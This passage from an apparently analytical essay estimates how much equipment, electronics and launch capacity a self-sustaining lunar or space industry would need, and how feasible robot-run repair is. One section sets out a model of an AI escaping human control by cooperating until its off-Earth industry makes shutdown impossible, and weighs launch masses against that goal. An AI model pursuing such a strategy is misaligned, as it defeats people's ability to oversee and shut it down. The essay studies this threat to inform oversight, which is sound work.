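If a set's electronics last ten years, one set needs 39 kilograms of replacements a year, so a 10-ton stock would in theory last about 250 years. Growing the industry uses up some of that stock, and a larger industry needs more replacements every year. The table doesn't include replacements made during growth.

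| Sets of equipment | Total mass | Stock left after growth | Years of replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 tons | 10 tons | 256 |
| 2 | 15 tons | 9.6 tons | 123 |
| 4 | 31 tons | 8.8 tons | 57 |
| 8 | 61 tons | 7.3 tons | 23 |
| 13 | 100 tons | 5.3 tons | 10 |
| 16 | 123 tons | 4.2 tons | 7 |

The 100-ton row matters most because Metzger's slow-growing industry levels off at roughly that size while chipmaking is being developed. If an industry of that size were cut off, its stock of replacement electronics would last about ten years, which is how long it would have to finish developing chipmaking.

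Even a single set would probably not get its 250 years, because electronics deteriorate in storage. If a fraction d of the stock goes bad each year and the industry uses u tons a year, the stock lasts:

(1 ÷ d) × ln(1 + d × S ÷ u) years

With storage losses of 2 percent a year, 10 tons would last about 90 years. Doubling the stock to 20 tons would add only 30 more.

Nobody has stored modern electronics for a century, so the 2 percent is only an illustration. Flash memory slowly loses the charge that holds its data, and some capacitors dry out. Tin and zinc coatings can grow fine metal whiskers that cause short circuits. A Lenovo Press guide to an AI server rack lists a storage range of −40 to 70°C and warns against zinc whiskers in the room.

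A store buried a meter deep at low lunar latitudes would stay at about −20°C, inside that range. Cold slows most chemical aging. A reaction with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a value often assumed for chip failures, runs more than 100 times slower at −20°C than at 25°C. Well-packed chips might therefore last far longer than the formula's estimate, though the capacitors and connectors around them might not.

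Radiation is a smaller problem for stored parts. China's Chang'e 4 lander measured about 13 micrograys an hour in silicon on the lunar surface, which comes to 29 grays over 250 years. Many ordinary chips can tolerate 50 grays or more. Solar storms would add to the dose, but a few meters of soil would block most of it. Radiation is more dangerous to chips in use, because a single energetic particle can trigger a short circuit that burns out a powered chip.

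Different parts also fail at different rates. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, an American supercomputer full of GPUs, the processors that run most AI models. It reports that the GPUs' memory went more than 30 times as long between errors as their other hardware. Not every error is a permanent failure, but a difference that large makes it hard to pack the right spares.

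Suppose half of a set's electronics last five years and the other half last 20. If the 10-ton stock has the same mix as the machines, the weaker parts run out after about 130 years, with three-quarters of the stronger ones unused. Packing more of the weaker parts would make the stock last about 205 years, but only if the designers knew the failure rates in advance.

The stock would also need a margin in case more parts fail than expected. If a part fails four times on average over the planned period, four spares are enough only 63 percent of the time. With 100 such kinds of part, a 90 percent chance of having enough of every kind takes 11 spares of each, or 1,100 in all. If one standard part could do all 100 jobs, about 430 spares would give the same chance.

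Spares also become useless when the machines change. A cut-off industry could avoid this by freezing its designs, since it would already have the parts in store and would not need a supplier to keep making them. But Metzger's plan depends on improving the machines in every generation. The new machines would have to keep the old connectors, voltages and software, or part of the stock would be unusable.

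### The AI's own processors

The 390 kilograms of electronics in Metzger's first set do not include the processors for a capable AI model, since people on Earth operate the early machines. Nvidia's current rack for AI work, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and about 1,300 chips in all. *Nvidia’s Vera Rubin Promises 10x Efficiency as AI Power Demands Surge* (Shein, 2026) gives its weight as close to two tons, or about 1.8 metric tons if those are American tons. One rack weighs more than four times as much as all the electronics in the first set.

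NVIDIA's figures for a 100-megawatt data center imply that each rack also needs about 180 kilowatts of power, nearly three times what the whole equipment set uses. The industry could try to make the extra solar panels and radiators itself.

If every new set came with its own rack, imported electronics would rise from 5 to 23 percent of the total mass. The 10-ton stock would then run out after just over two doublings.

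A workshop of 21 machines probably doesn't need a whole rack of computing. The rack has 20.7 trillion bytes of fast memory, enough for 20 copies of a model that fills a trillion bytes. A server with eight GPUs of the previous generation could hold at least one copy, and NVIDIA lists the server's weight as 168 kilograms. With one such server in each set, the stock would last for about 4.2 doublings, close to the 4.7 it would last without any AI processors. Several sets could also share a rack.

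Processors wear out whether or not the factory grows. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, draws on a study of the 18,688 GPUs in Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. The GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, although replacements installed in 2017 often lasted more than three years. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM has seen hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in newer AI clusters, and that the vendor had to repair many of the failures.

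The next table applies these rates to one equipment set that never grows. It assumes the working processors arrive separately from the 10-ton stock, and it ignores storage losses.

| What the stock has to maintain | Electronics used per year | How long 10 tons last |
|---|---|---|
| One set without AI processors | 39 kg | About 250 years |
| One set and an eight-GPU server, replaced every 2.8 years | 99 kg | About 100 years |
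| One set and a rack, with 2–5% of its compute trays replaced each month | 160–350 kg | 28–61 years |
| One set and a rack, replaced whole every 2.8 years | 680 kg | About 15 years |

The last row is too pessimistic, because a rack's frame, pipes and power bars should outlast its chips. The row above it is based on the trays in Nvidia's previous rack, which Lenovo Press lists at 29 kilograms each, with 18 to a rack. Throwing out a whole tray for one bad chip is wasteful, but the main processors in that rack are soldered down, so replacing one means replacing its module. Shein describes the modules in the Vera Rubin rack as sliding out in seconds, so the spares could be lighter.

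Companies on Earth keep only small reserves because they can get more. Lenovo recommends keeping spare trays equal to at least 2 percent of those in use, to support repairs by the next business day. *Story of Two GPUs* projects that larger clusters would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to keep running through failures. An industry that received no deliveries would need several times its working hardware to last even a decade at the failure rate of the Titan supercomputer.

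It could also let its computing shrink. Four Rubin GPUs have enough memory for a trillion-byte model. If failures came at random at Titan's average rate, 72 GPUs with no spares would fall to four in about eight years. The AI would keep working after the first failures, though with less and less capacity to run the factory.

### Importing chips or making them

Metzger and colleagues also ran their model with no chips made on the Moon, and again with no electronics made there. Both times, the mass launched from Earth grew exponentially along with the industry. If electronics made up 5 percent of the mass, the 40,000 tons of equipment in the fast case would contain about 2,000 tons of them, whereas the model lands only 41 tons in all when the industry learns to make its own. The researchers conclude that within a few decades chips alone would become too expensive to launch, so the industry needs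 full closure.

Freitas and Zachary suggested stopping at 90 to 95 percent closure because extracting the last few percent of the chemical elements would take 10 to 10,000 times as much raw material. Given the weight of a chip plant, it may similarly make sense to ship electronics rather than make them on site.

A local plant saves launch mass only when the electronics it replaces weigh more than the plant does. A plant of mass P breaks even when the industry's mass reaches P ÷ v, where v is the fraction of that mass made up of the electronics the plant replaces. A 100-ton plant that replaced all imported electronics, at 5 percent of the industry's mass, would break even at 2,000 tons.

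Most of that 5 percent, however, is parts that are easier to make than chips, such as circuit boards, connectors, capacitors and housings. In a 100-ton factory with 25,000 chips, the bare chips would weigh only 4.5 kilograms in all. At that ratio, an industry that imported only bare chips and made everything else could reach about 220,000 tons on a 10-ton stock, and a 100-ton chip plant would not save any launch mass until the industry passed 2 million tons. Protective packages would make the chips several times heavier and lower both figures, but for a long time importing chips would still take less launch mass than shipping a plant.

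So while shipments continue, Freitas and Zachary's advice holds for chips well beyond the first few thousand tons, and an industry would save more by learning to make circuit boards than by building a chip plant. Metzger's conclusion holds for an industry that imports complete electronics, or for one that keeps doubling until even bare chips add up to thousands of tons.

If shipments might stop, launch mass is no longer the deciding factor. An industry without a chip plant would eventually run out of chips, however cheap they had been to import, but a stock could last a long time. If chips worked for ten years, the 100-ton factory would need less than half a kilogram of bare chips a year, so a 10-ton stock would last longer than chips could plausibly be stored. To use bare chips, the factory would have to make its own boards and solder, and ordinary solder is mostly tin, which is very scarce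 in lunar soil.

AI processors are harder to import in this stripped-down form. Their memory sits in the same package, joined to the processor by thousands of microscopic connections, so a young industry would probably have to import the complete package.

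## Could such an industry run and repair itself without people?

NASA's 1980 team tried to estimate how much information its lunar factory would need. Freitas and Zachary give totals of about 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) to operate the 100-ton seed and 272 billion bits (34 gigabytes) to describe it, though they thought both were probably too high. The description would have filled 14 of IBM's largest disk drives of 1980, each the size of a cabinet. It now fits on a fingernail-sized memory card, and one of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks has enough fast memory for about 600 copies.

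Spread over a million parts, 272 billion bits comes to 34 kilobytes per part, enough to record each part's material, shape and position, so storage is not the hard part of information closure. But this record only describes the factory as designed. A robot repairing a stuck valve also has to find out what has happened to that particular valve, then remove it without breaking the pipe.

The 1980 team allotted its repair robots 4 billion of the 16 billion operating bits, so it expected repair to be demanding. NASA's *Realization*, the study's section on how to start building such a system, predicted very complex software and recommended putting the first factory close to Earth so that people could intervene.

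### Working by remote control

Bootstrapping plans put off the problem by relying on teleoperation. Metzger and colleagues would have operators on Earth work in a simulation of the lunar site. An operator screws two parts together in the simulation, which responds at once, and the robot on the Moon copies the movements as closely as it can. The software then corrects the simulation to match what happened. This works as long as the simulation predicts correctly, but the operator still learns of a crossed thread or a jammed bolt 2.5 seconds late.

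Suppose a repair needs 100 corrections, and an operator on Earth has to wait for a reply before making each one. The waiting adds about four minutes on the Moon, nearly three hours on an asteroid 15 million kilometers from Earth, and 33 to 100 hours or more in the main belt. An AI system running on site would avoid this delay.

Teleoperation also takes many people. Keeping one robot busy around the clock takes at least four operators working 40-hour weeks. The 60 robots in Metzger's slow case would need about 250 operators, but the 100,000 in the fast case would need more than 400,000. Under the plan, the robots therefore take over control in stages, described using roboticist Hans Moravec's scale of robot intelligence.

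| Generation | Who controls the robots | Moravec's level | What the robots can do | Expected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operators on Earth or astronauts nearby | Insect | Give preset responses to sensors | Already common |
| 2 | Operators on Earth | Lizard | Recognize objects by their function | 2020 |
| 3 | Operators, with experiments in autonomy | Lizard | Same | 2020 |
| 4 | Robots under close supervision | Mouse | Learn from success and failure | 2030 |
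| 5 | Robots under loose supervision | Mouse | Same | 2030 |
| 6 | Robots, almost entirely | Monkey | Keep a mental model of the world and other agents | 2040 |
| Later | Robots | Human | Reason abstractly and handle the unexpected | 2050 |

The paper's table puts the sixth generation at monkey level, but according to the text, mouse level would be enough to finish the lunar stage.

Moravec's levels have not arrived in order. Warehouse robots can already handle thousands of kinds of object, so the lizard level came roughly on time. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI systems have also begun producing original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics. That is abstract reasoning, which Moravec's scale puts at 2050.

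The evidence on learning from experience, the mouse level, is mixed. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), AI systems played a complex board game repeatedly and showed little sign of improving. But *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found that newer language models adapted better than older ones after failing at simple control tasks. On two of these tasks, most of the newer models did no better than the older ones on the first try but improved much more on later tries.

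### What robots could do in 2026

Robots are much better at moving things than at fitting them together. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, report that warehouse robots pick and place goods with more than 99 percent reliability, based on interviews with roboticists. They found much weaker results for tasks that resemble repair:

- No robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a PC. One system plugged in rigid connectors every time but took 27 seconds for each. The battery maker CATL claims 99 percent reliability for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs.
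- Robots from the company Physical Intelligence could turn a key in a lock, but they averaged only about 52 percent across a set of such challenges.
- The closest attempt at assembling flat-pack furniture involved a robot that positioned one type of plank while a person drove all the screws.

The robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, and few of the demonstrations included objects or places the robots had not trained on.

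But progress has been fast. The roboticist Benjie Holson expected the 15 challenges in that set to take years, and Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months (Scientific American, *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*). In September 2026, the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids completed 56 percent of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A version trained without the company's data on human behavior completed 9 percent.

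Simple robot hands often do better than complicated ones. In Google DeepMind's own results, quoted in eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, a two-fingered gripper succeeded at precise insertion 89.6 percent of the time, while a five-fingered hand succeeded at a screwing task only 36 percent of the time.

Robots still struggle with long tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that they succeed at 12 percent of household tasks. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* contrasts the best score on the benchmark behind that figure, 12.4 percent, with 89.4 percent on another benchmark, RLBench. Both benchmarks run in simulation, so the gap probably comes more from the length and variety of the tasks than from the difference between a laboratory and a home. Because errors accumulate over many steps, a 20-step repair succeeds 82 percent of the time if each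 step works 99 percent of the time, but only 36 percent of the time if each step works 95 percent of the time.

General-purpose AI models are still poor at moving robots directly. Berman and colleagues had language models operate a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, and the best completed 5.5 percent of the tasks. None could make a humanoid stand up from the floor. The models did much better when they supervised a separate neural network that could already move the robot. Even then, the best score on a set of navigation tasks was 54 out of 100. One of those tasks required the model to notice that something was silently corrupting its commands, which is similar to the diagnosis a lunar factory would need. Anthropic, which ran the tests, has since released stronger models.

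### Who maintains automated factories

At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure's humanoid robots ran for more than 1,250 hours over six months, or about seven hours a day. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes hardware failures as minimal and says the forearm failed most often. But Assembly Magazine points out that the company did not share data on how well the robots met their performance goals. The published hours don't show how often people had to step in.

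Most humanoids have done less than that. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that shipments quadrupled in 2026 but that most of the machines were still in labs and showrooms.

Ordinary industrial robots have a much longer record, and people maintain them. The Spartanburg body shop had 106 maintenance technicians on a line with 477 robots, according to an older article in Reliable Plant. If each technician works 40 hours a week, that is about nine hours per robot per week, although the technicians also look after other equipment. Lights-out factories, which can run with nobody on the floor, also have staff. Fanuc planned to open an "unmanned" robot factory in 1980 with 100 supervisory staff, according to Freitas and Zachary.

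Automated laboratories also have trouble checking what they make. In 2023, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory spent 17 days mixing and baking powders to make new materials, choosing many of the recipes itself. Other chemists later argued that its software had misread X-ray results and misidentified many of the products. A lunar factory that made a similar mistake could build bad parts into its next generation of machines.

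### When repair takes all the time

How much repair a factory can afford depends on how often its parts fail and how long its robots take to fix them. Take the 1980 factory, with a million parts. Suppose 90 percent are brackets, bolts and other fixed parts that last 1,000 years on average. Another 9 percent are moving or heated parts that last 20 years, and 1 percent are bearings, seals and cutting tools that last five. These lifetimes are invented, but they give a yearly number of failures:

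900,000/1,000 + 90,000/20 + 10,000/5 = 7,400

The factory has about 20 failures a day. If each repair takes four robot-hours, including finding the fault and testing the result, it needs 81 robot-hours a day for repairs.

Suppose the factory has 20 robots that each average 10 hours of work a day, because it stops during the lunar night. They supply 200 robot-hours a day. To build a copy of the factory in two calendar years, they have to install about 1,370 parts a day, which takes 114 robot-hours at five minutes per part. Repair and growth together take 195 robot-hours a day, just under the 200 available.

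| Case | Repair hours per day | Hours left for growth | Time to build a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures above | 81 | 119 | 2 years |
| Parts last half as long | 162 | 38 | 6 years |
| Each repair takes 10 hours | 203 | None | Never |
| Each repair has 20 steps that work 95% of the time, and robots start over after a failure | 226 | None | Never |

Growth stops if parts fail about 2.5 times as often as in the first case, or if repairs take about 2.5 times as long. Past that point, machines break faster than the robots can fix them. Building a larger factory doesn't help, because doubling its size doubles the number of failures as well as the number of robots.

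More robots per factory would help, but robots break down too. If a robot runs for 200 hours between failures and each repair takes 40 hours of robot work, the fleet spends a fifth of its working time repairing itself. If each repair took 200 hours, the fleet would spend all of its working time on repairs.

In this example, the factory runs short of robot time long before it runs short of parts. Twenty replacements a day use 1.5 percent of the parts it makes. Replacements would use up all its output only if the average part lasted two years.

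A factory could therefore save time by replacing whole modules instead of finding the faulty part. Discarding a ten-part module at each failure would use 15 percent of output, but discarding a 100-part module would use about 150 percent, so the factory would have to strip the larger modules and reuse the good parts. Metzger and colleagues make an even more generous allowance, usually assuming that machines retire after one generation so that old ones can replace new ones that fail beyond repair.

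Judging by the BMW figures, four hours per repair and 20 failures a day may be optimistic. If a lunar factory had 500 machines and each needed nine hours of maintenance a week, the work would take about 640 hours a day, more than three times what the 20 robots could supply. A car plant runs its machines hard, and its technicians also do preventive work, so a slower factory might need less. But the work would take longer if the robots were slower than the technicians.

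### What better AI would change

Very capable AI would help most with design and planning. If the parts list that NASA's team never compiled would take 50,000 hours, a thousand copies of an AI model working at human speed could finish it in about two days. Shubov estimates that the design work would take hundreds of thousands of expert-years. If that means 200,000 years of 2,000 hours each, 100,000 copies working without breaks would need about five and a half months.

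AI could also redesign the factory to suit its robots. Rivière and Denain note that a factory, unlike a home, can be designed around its machines and kept the same from day to day. Designers could replace loose cables with rigid plugs, shape parts for two-fingered grippers, and place the bearings most likely to fail where a robot can reach them. Robots could therefore probably do more in a purpose-built factory than household benchmarks suggest.

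Binder argues that robot hardware is already good enough. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, which shows that a machine can do skilled work if its controller is competent. This is a good reason to expect robots to improve as AI does. An AI controller on the Moon would also replace Metzger's operators on Earth. But human technicians repaired the remote manipulators.

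AI might find substitutes for scarce elements and simpler equipment, but better designs would not put more carbon in lunar soil or make a chip plant light enough for a small rocket. AI would also have to test the substitutes and equipment, and many tests take at least as long as the process being tested. For example, the experimental furnace LR-1 took two days to heat 25 kilograms of simulated soil. The Apollo missions brought back only 382 kilograms of lunar material, enough for about 15 such batches, so much of the testing on real soil would have to happen on the Moon.

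Proving that parts last takes time as well. If a group of parts runs for a total of T years without a failure, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/T per year. To show that a bearing fails less than once in 20 years, they would need a total of 60 years of running without a failure, which they could get by running 120 bearings for six months. This calculation assumes that failures come at random. Wear that begins only after five years would not show up in a six-month test unless engineers found a reliable way to speed it up.

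Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that almost nobody is estimating how much time and what resources capable AI would need to develop particular physical technologies. No such estimate exists for a closed lunar industry.

### How fast could a robot economy double?

Several researchers have estimated how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. Binder finds that output could double about once a year. Binder starts with US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, adds robots and chips as products, and uses von Neumann's method to calculate the fastest growth the economy could sustain if it reinvested its output.

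| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested | About 1 year |
| Construction delays included | Well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |

Binder assumes AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, but no new production methods. Better methods would speed up growth. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, the result would barely change, because they make up a small share of output.

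In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from the research institute Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week. They describe three phases: AI first directs human workers, then robots reproduce without people, and finally machines build things with atomic precision. To estimate robot doubling times, Forethought starts with how long a dollar's worth of physical capital takes to produce a dollar of new value. One critic objected that once robots made labor cheap, land and capital would become the expensive inputs and slow growth. Forethought replied that the estimate already includes the cost of extracting resources, and that producers have found new supplies as old ones ran down.

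Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, examined the track record of real factories. The world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and production was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base and mostly for research or marketing. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The supply of precision gearboxes for robot joints would limit output to about 500,000 humanoids a year until suppliers expanded. In the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with massive government funding. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the expansion and leave out robots that build robots, so their figures are a better guide to the first few years than to later ones.

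All these estimates describe growth on Earth, and Binder's would be hard to transfer to the Moon. The 402 industries already exist on Earth, but a lunar seed would have to build its own versions of those it needed. Binder also argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. But with nobody on site, a single essential task that robots couldn't do might stop growth.

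Raw materials would also cost more. Mining is only about 1 percent of output in Binder's economy, so even large cost increases would slow growth only slightly. But a kilogram of copper takes roughly 170 kilograms of typical ore on Earth but 70 tons of soil on the Moon, about 400 times as much. The industry would face similar ratios for any scarce element it couldn't replace with a more common one.

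Doubling every week would be even harder with known technology. If an industry spent all its power on making solar panels, each panel would have to generate the energy used to make it in about 10 days for the power supply to double in a week. That is half the time in the very optimistic estimate based on LR-1. More efficient furnaces might make that possible, but the printers in Metzger's lunar model would still take two to three and a half weeks to print their own weight, even at the model's high assumed speeds.

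## How large a launch would an AI outside human control need?

The writer Charles Platt described an early version of this scenario in a passage quoted by Elon University. He expected robots that served people as efficiently as possible to look for cheap energy and materials in a place with little regulation. They would go to the asteroid belt, which would have no rules on pollution, noise or safety, and drop their products to Earth.

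Platt's robots still work for people, but Potapov considers an AI system that wants to escape human control. He starts from a model by Saklakov in which the AI either risks being shut down by people at each step or accepts a one-time loss to remove the threat by force. Potapov adds a third choice, in which the AI cooperates while it still needs Earth's factories and invests in industry off Earth until people can no longer switch it off. An early conflict would cut off its supply of precision parts when it needed them most. He estimates that the whole process would take several decades to a century, which gives him some hope because people would have time to improve their oversight.

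The long wait also weakens Potapov's argument. If people had a 5 percent chance of shutting the AI down each year, it would have only a 21 percent chance of lasting 30 years. At 1 percent a year, the chance would be 74 percent. Potapov expects the risk to fall as the AI becomes more independent, but if chips are among the last things it stops importing, it would stay vulnerable for most of that time.

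An AI with its own industry in space might still use Earth's resources too. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that humans destroy chimpanzee habitat despite already having plenty of land, because they can keep what they have and take more.

Some advocates of space industry also see dangers in it. Ellery thinks that self-copying machines need capable AI, but that people must limit the harm it can do. Metzger and colleagues warn instead that the first nation to control such an industry could keep its lead forever.

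Others doubt that any of this is close. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) notes that no existing system can copy or repair itself off Earth without supplies from Earth, and that no AI has ever kept an off-world facility running for decades. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* calls pilot plants for local resources a credible goal for the next 10 to 20 years, but says broad industrial renewal will take decades longer.

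### Three aims and their masses

The least demanding aim is to keep running for some years on the hardware the AI launches with. One of Nvidia's 1.8-ton Vera Rubin racks could still hold a trillion-byte model after about eight years without spares, if its hardware failed at the same rate as the Titan supercomputer's. The rack's 180-kilowatt power supply would add 2 to 3 tons at the weights Shubov cites for large space reactors. My guess is that radiators might add another ton. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* says nobody has yet deployed high-performance radiators on the scale of an orbital data center.

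That makes about 5 tons. Adding Metzger's 7.7-ton workshop and 10 tons of spare electronics brings the total to about 23 tons, which might last 15 to 60 years if robots could do all the repairs. Solar panels could replace the reactor, but keeping the rack running through a two-week lunar night would take more than 300 tons of batteries. The rack could instead shut down at night or stay in an orbit with nearly constant sunlight.

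The second aim is to grow until the imported parts run out. Electronics make up about 5 percent of the mass of Metzger's equipment. Adding the scarce elements and ball bearings, in the amounts estimated for the 1980 factory, raises the imported share to 6.6 percent. Including the model's early robots, which also come from Earth, would raise it to about 12 percent. A 200-ton industry would therefore need 20 to 31 tons landed, including the first workshop, and a 2,000-ton industry would need about 140 to 245 tons. These figures leave out the AI's processors. They also depend on the workshop being able to make everything else, although its first products would be crude.

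Growing without limit requires full closure. The lowest relevant figures are the 70 tons at the bottom of NASA's range and the 72 tons that Metzger's mature lunar industry sends to the asteroid belt. But Metzger argues that a fully closed factory would weigh more than NASA's 100 tons, because it would need more manufacturing processes. The highest, about 3,700 tons, is for a closed industry with 10,000 machines.

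The table converts these masses using Metzger's ratio of about four tons in low Earth orbit for each ton landed on the Moon.

| Aim | Landed on the Moon | In low Earth orbit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run for years on shipped hardware | 5–23 tons | 20–92 tons | Calculated from published weights and failure rates; radiator mass is a guess |
| Grow to 200–2,000 tons, then stop | 20–245 tons | 80–980 tons | Calculated from a design nobody has built |
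| Grow without limit | 70–3,700 tons | 280–14,800 tons | Guesses at both ends; no complete parts list exists |

Both limits of the third range are rough. A very clever design might weigh less than 70 tons, and a closed industry might need far more than 10,000 machines.

### From tons to launches

Metzger's ratio is probably too low for cargo. Going from low Earth orbit to the lunar surface takes a speed change of about 5.9 kilometers per second. With the hydrogen engines his team assumes, whose exhaust leaves at about 4.46 kilometers per second, the mass in orbit for each ton landed is:

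e^(5.9 ÷ 4.46) ≈ 3.75 tons

Four tons in orbit therefore become less than 1.1 tons on the Moon, including the lander's engines, tanks and legs. If half the landed mass were cargo, each ton of cargo would require about 7.5 tons in orbit.

SpaceX's Starship has a heavier structure. Suppose it weighs 120 tons empty and carries 100 tons of cargo, SpaceX's goal for its payload. Its methane engines have a slower exhaust, about 3.7 kilometers per second, so the trip would take about 870 tons of propellant. At 100 tons per tanker, that would require nine tanker flights plus the launch of the ship. Cutting the cargo to 20 tons would save only three of the ten launches, because the ship would still have to land its 120 tons of structure.

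Published estimates of the flights needed for NASA's planned crewed landings vary more widely. Greenwood (2026) reports in *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* that Elon Musk expects six or eight refueling flights, while Charlie Precourt of NASA's safety advisory panel has suggested as many as 22 launches. Dinner (2026), in *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need*, describes refueling in two orbits and says the number of flights is still unknown.

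Each landing would therefore take 7 to 22 launches, counting the ship itself. If each landing delivers 100 tons of cargo, the first aim would take one landing and the second up to three, or as many as 66 launches. The third could take from one to 37 landings, and 37 landings would take about 800 launches at the pessimistic rate of 22 each. The first cargo landers will probably carry much less. NASA has asked SpaceX and Blue Origin for versions that deliver 12 to 15 tons. At 15 tons per landing, a 100-ton seed would take seven landings, or 49 to 154 launches.

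None of this is possible yet. In November 2026, SpaceX caught a Starship upper stage returning from orbit for the first time, after 22 hours and 14 orbits, but lost the booster. Greenwood points out that SpaceX still has to show that the ship can quickly fly again, dock with another ship and transfer large amounts of propellant. Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026) reports that Starship has moved several tons of liquid oxygen between its own tanks. Spacecraft have transferred conventional propellants in orbit since 1978, but never hundreds of tons of supercold ones.

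Small cargoes can reach the Moon without refueling. Blue Origin designed its Blue Moon Mark 1 lander to take up to 3 tons there on a single launch. The heaviest item in Metzger's first set, the 2-ton power station, is within that limit, and three landers could in principle carry the whole set.

Launch capacity may also stop being much of an obstacle. Kovac (2026), in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, reports Musk's claim that Starship will one day launch more than a million tons a year. Landing a 3,000-ton seed would require about 33,000 tons in orbit, at about 11 tons per ton of cargo landed. Launching that much would take about 12 days at a million tons a year. Musk's predictions often run late, but a safety argument that depends on launches being scarce could fail within a few decades.

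### Why one launch would not be enough

The smallest published seeds depend on years of deliveries and remote control from Earth. If all of Metzger's 12 tons arrived at once, engineers would have to design the later parts before they knew what had gone wrong with the first machines.

Metzger expects a lot to go wrong, and thinks getting 100 tons of factory to work all at once would be overwhelming. If a robot broke with nobody there to repair it, production might stop until a replacement arrived, and the replacement could fail in the same way because nobody had found the cause. He would first test each new machine at Moon-like sites on Earth, and would prefer to have astronauts nearby on the Moon.

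Developing the seed would probably cost far more than launching it. Metzger's team estimated that launching a 12-ton seed to low orbit would cost about $0.5 billion. Metzger later estimated the hardware cost at $17 billion to $60 billion by multiplying the price of the International Space Station, about $360 million per ton, by the 48 to 168 tons in low orbit. But most of that mass would be propellant. Counting only the 12 to 42 tons that reach the Moon gives $4 billion to $15 billion. Metzger thinks factory equipment should be cheaper than a space station, but the hardware would probably still cost several times as much as the launch.

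Equipment also wears out and has to be replaced. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* models a settlement that adds 3,000 tons of equipment a year. It would reach its target size in 9 years if nothing wore out, but takes about 13 with normal retirement. If it adds only 1,000 tons a year, it never reaches the target. These figures are consistent with a target of about 27,000 tons and a retirement rate of about 6 percent a year. At that rate, 1,000 tons of new equipment a year could sustain only about 17,000 tons. In a separate case, a local production plant cuts ten years of deliveries from 1,000 tons to 419, but still needs imported inputs.

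Nobody has run a closed factory even on Earth, where air, water and repair crews are available. A convincing test would continue until the factory's copy had made a working copy of its own. At the pace NASA planned in 1980, that would take six years on the Moon, including unpacking. Engineers would first have to build and test the mines, refineries and chip plant. Such a program would need many suppliers, large test sites and a long series of flights, so people would have years to notice it and decide whether to let it continue.

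### Could better design shrink the seed?

A superhuman designer might find a much smaller set of machines than human engineers have found. At the average machine weight in Metzger's model, a closed industry would fit into one 100-ton landing if it needed about 270 machines instead of 10,000, and nobody has shown that such a reduction is impossible.

The evidence that seeds have become lighter is weaker than it seems. Metzger's team argues that three decades of progress have reduced their mass, and cites its excavators, which weigh 0.35 tons in total, against 4.4 tons for NASA's mining robots. But its excavators supply only 20 kilograms of soil an hour, while NASA's robots had to supply about 470. Per kilogram dug per hour, the newer machines are nearly twice as heavy, although the team deliberately included more of them than the seed needed.

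A more radical possibility is molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build products by placing atoms or small molecules one at a time. Freitas and Merkle base their case on a robot arm designed by the engineer Eric Drexler, which has about 4 million atoms and 50 parts. The arm weighs about 50 times as much as one of its parts, whereas Freitas and Merkle give a ratio of 35,000 for chip-making equipment. If the arm placed a million atoms a second, it could assemble its own mass in about four seconds.

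If arms could double every four seconds, one arm would become a ton of arms in about five minutes. The need for purified molecules, a clean enclosure, power, cooling and instructions would prevent this, and the calculation leaves all of it out. Like von Neumann's machine, the arm starts with a well-supplied stockroom. The comparison with chips is also uneven, because a chip machine must be able to make complete chips, while the ratio of 50 doesn't account for the equipment that feeds the arm.

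Raw materials and energy would still matter. Drexler's designs consist largely of carbon, and extracting a ton of carbon takes about 8,000 tons of average lunar soil, or 22 tons of rock like the asteroid Bennu's. Separating a kilogram of silicon from oxygen takes at least 9 kilowatt-hours, however small the machinery. A square meter of solar cells with 20 percent efficiency would supply that in about 33 hours of sunlight, so very thin, light machinery could still grow much faster than any factory described so far.

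Bacteria are good evidence that tiny self-copying systems can exist, and some copy themselves in less than an hour. But they live in water and need suitable nutrients, and none can turn dry rock into solar panels and computers. Metzger and colleagues compare a seed made with nanotechnology to single-celled life on Earth's once-barren continents. They left such a seed out of their model because the technology did not exist, and nobody has built Drexler's arm since.

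If molecular manufacturing worked as its proponents describe, the seed might weigh kilograms or less, and the mass ranges above would no longer apply. That figure is a guess, because the technology has no working prototype. An AI with such machinery would also have little reason to start on the Moon, since Earth has far more accessible carbon, water and power. The danger would therefore begin on Earth, well before any launch.

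### If people build the industry first

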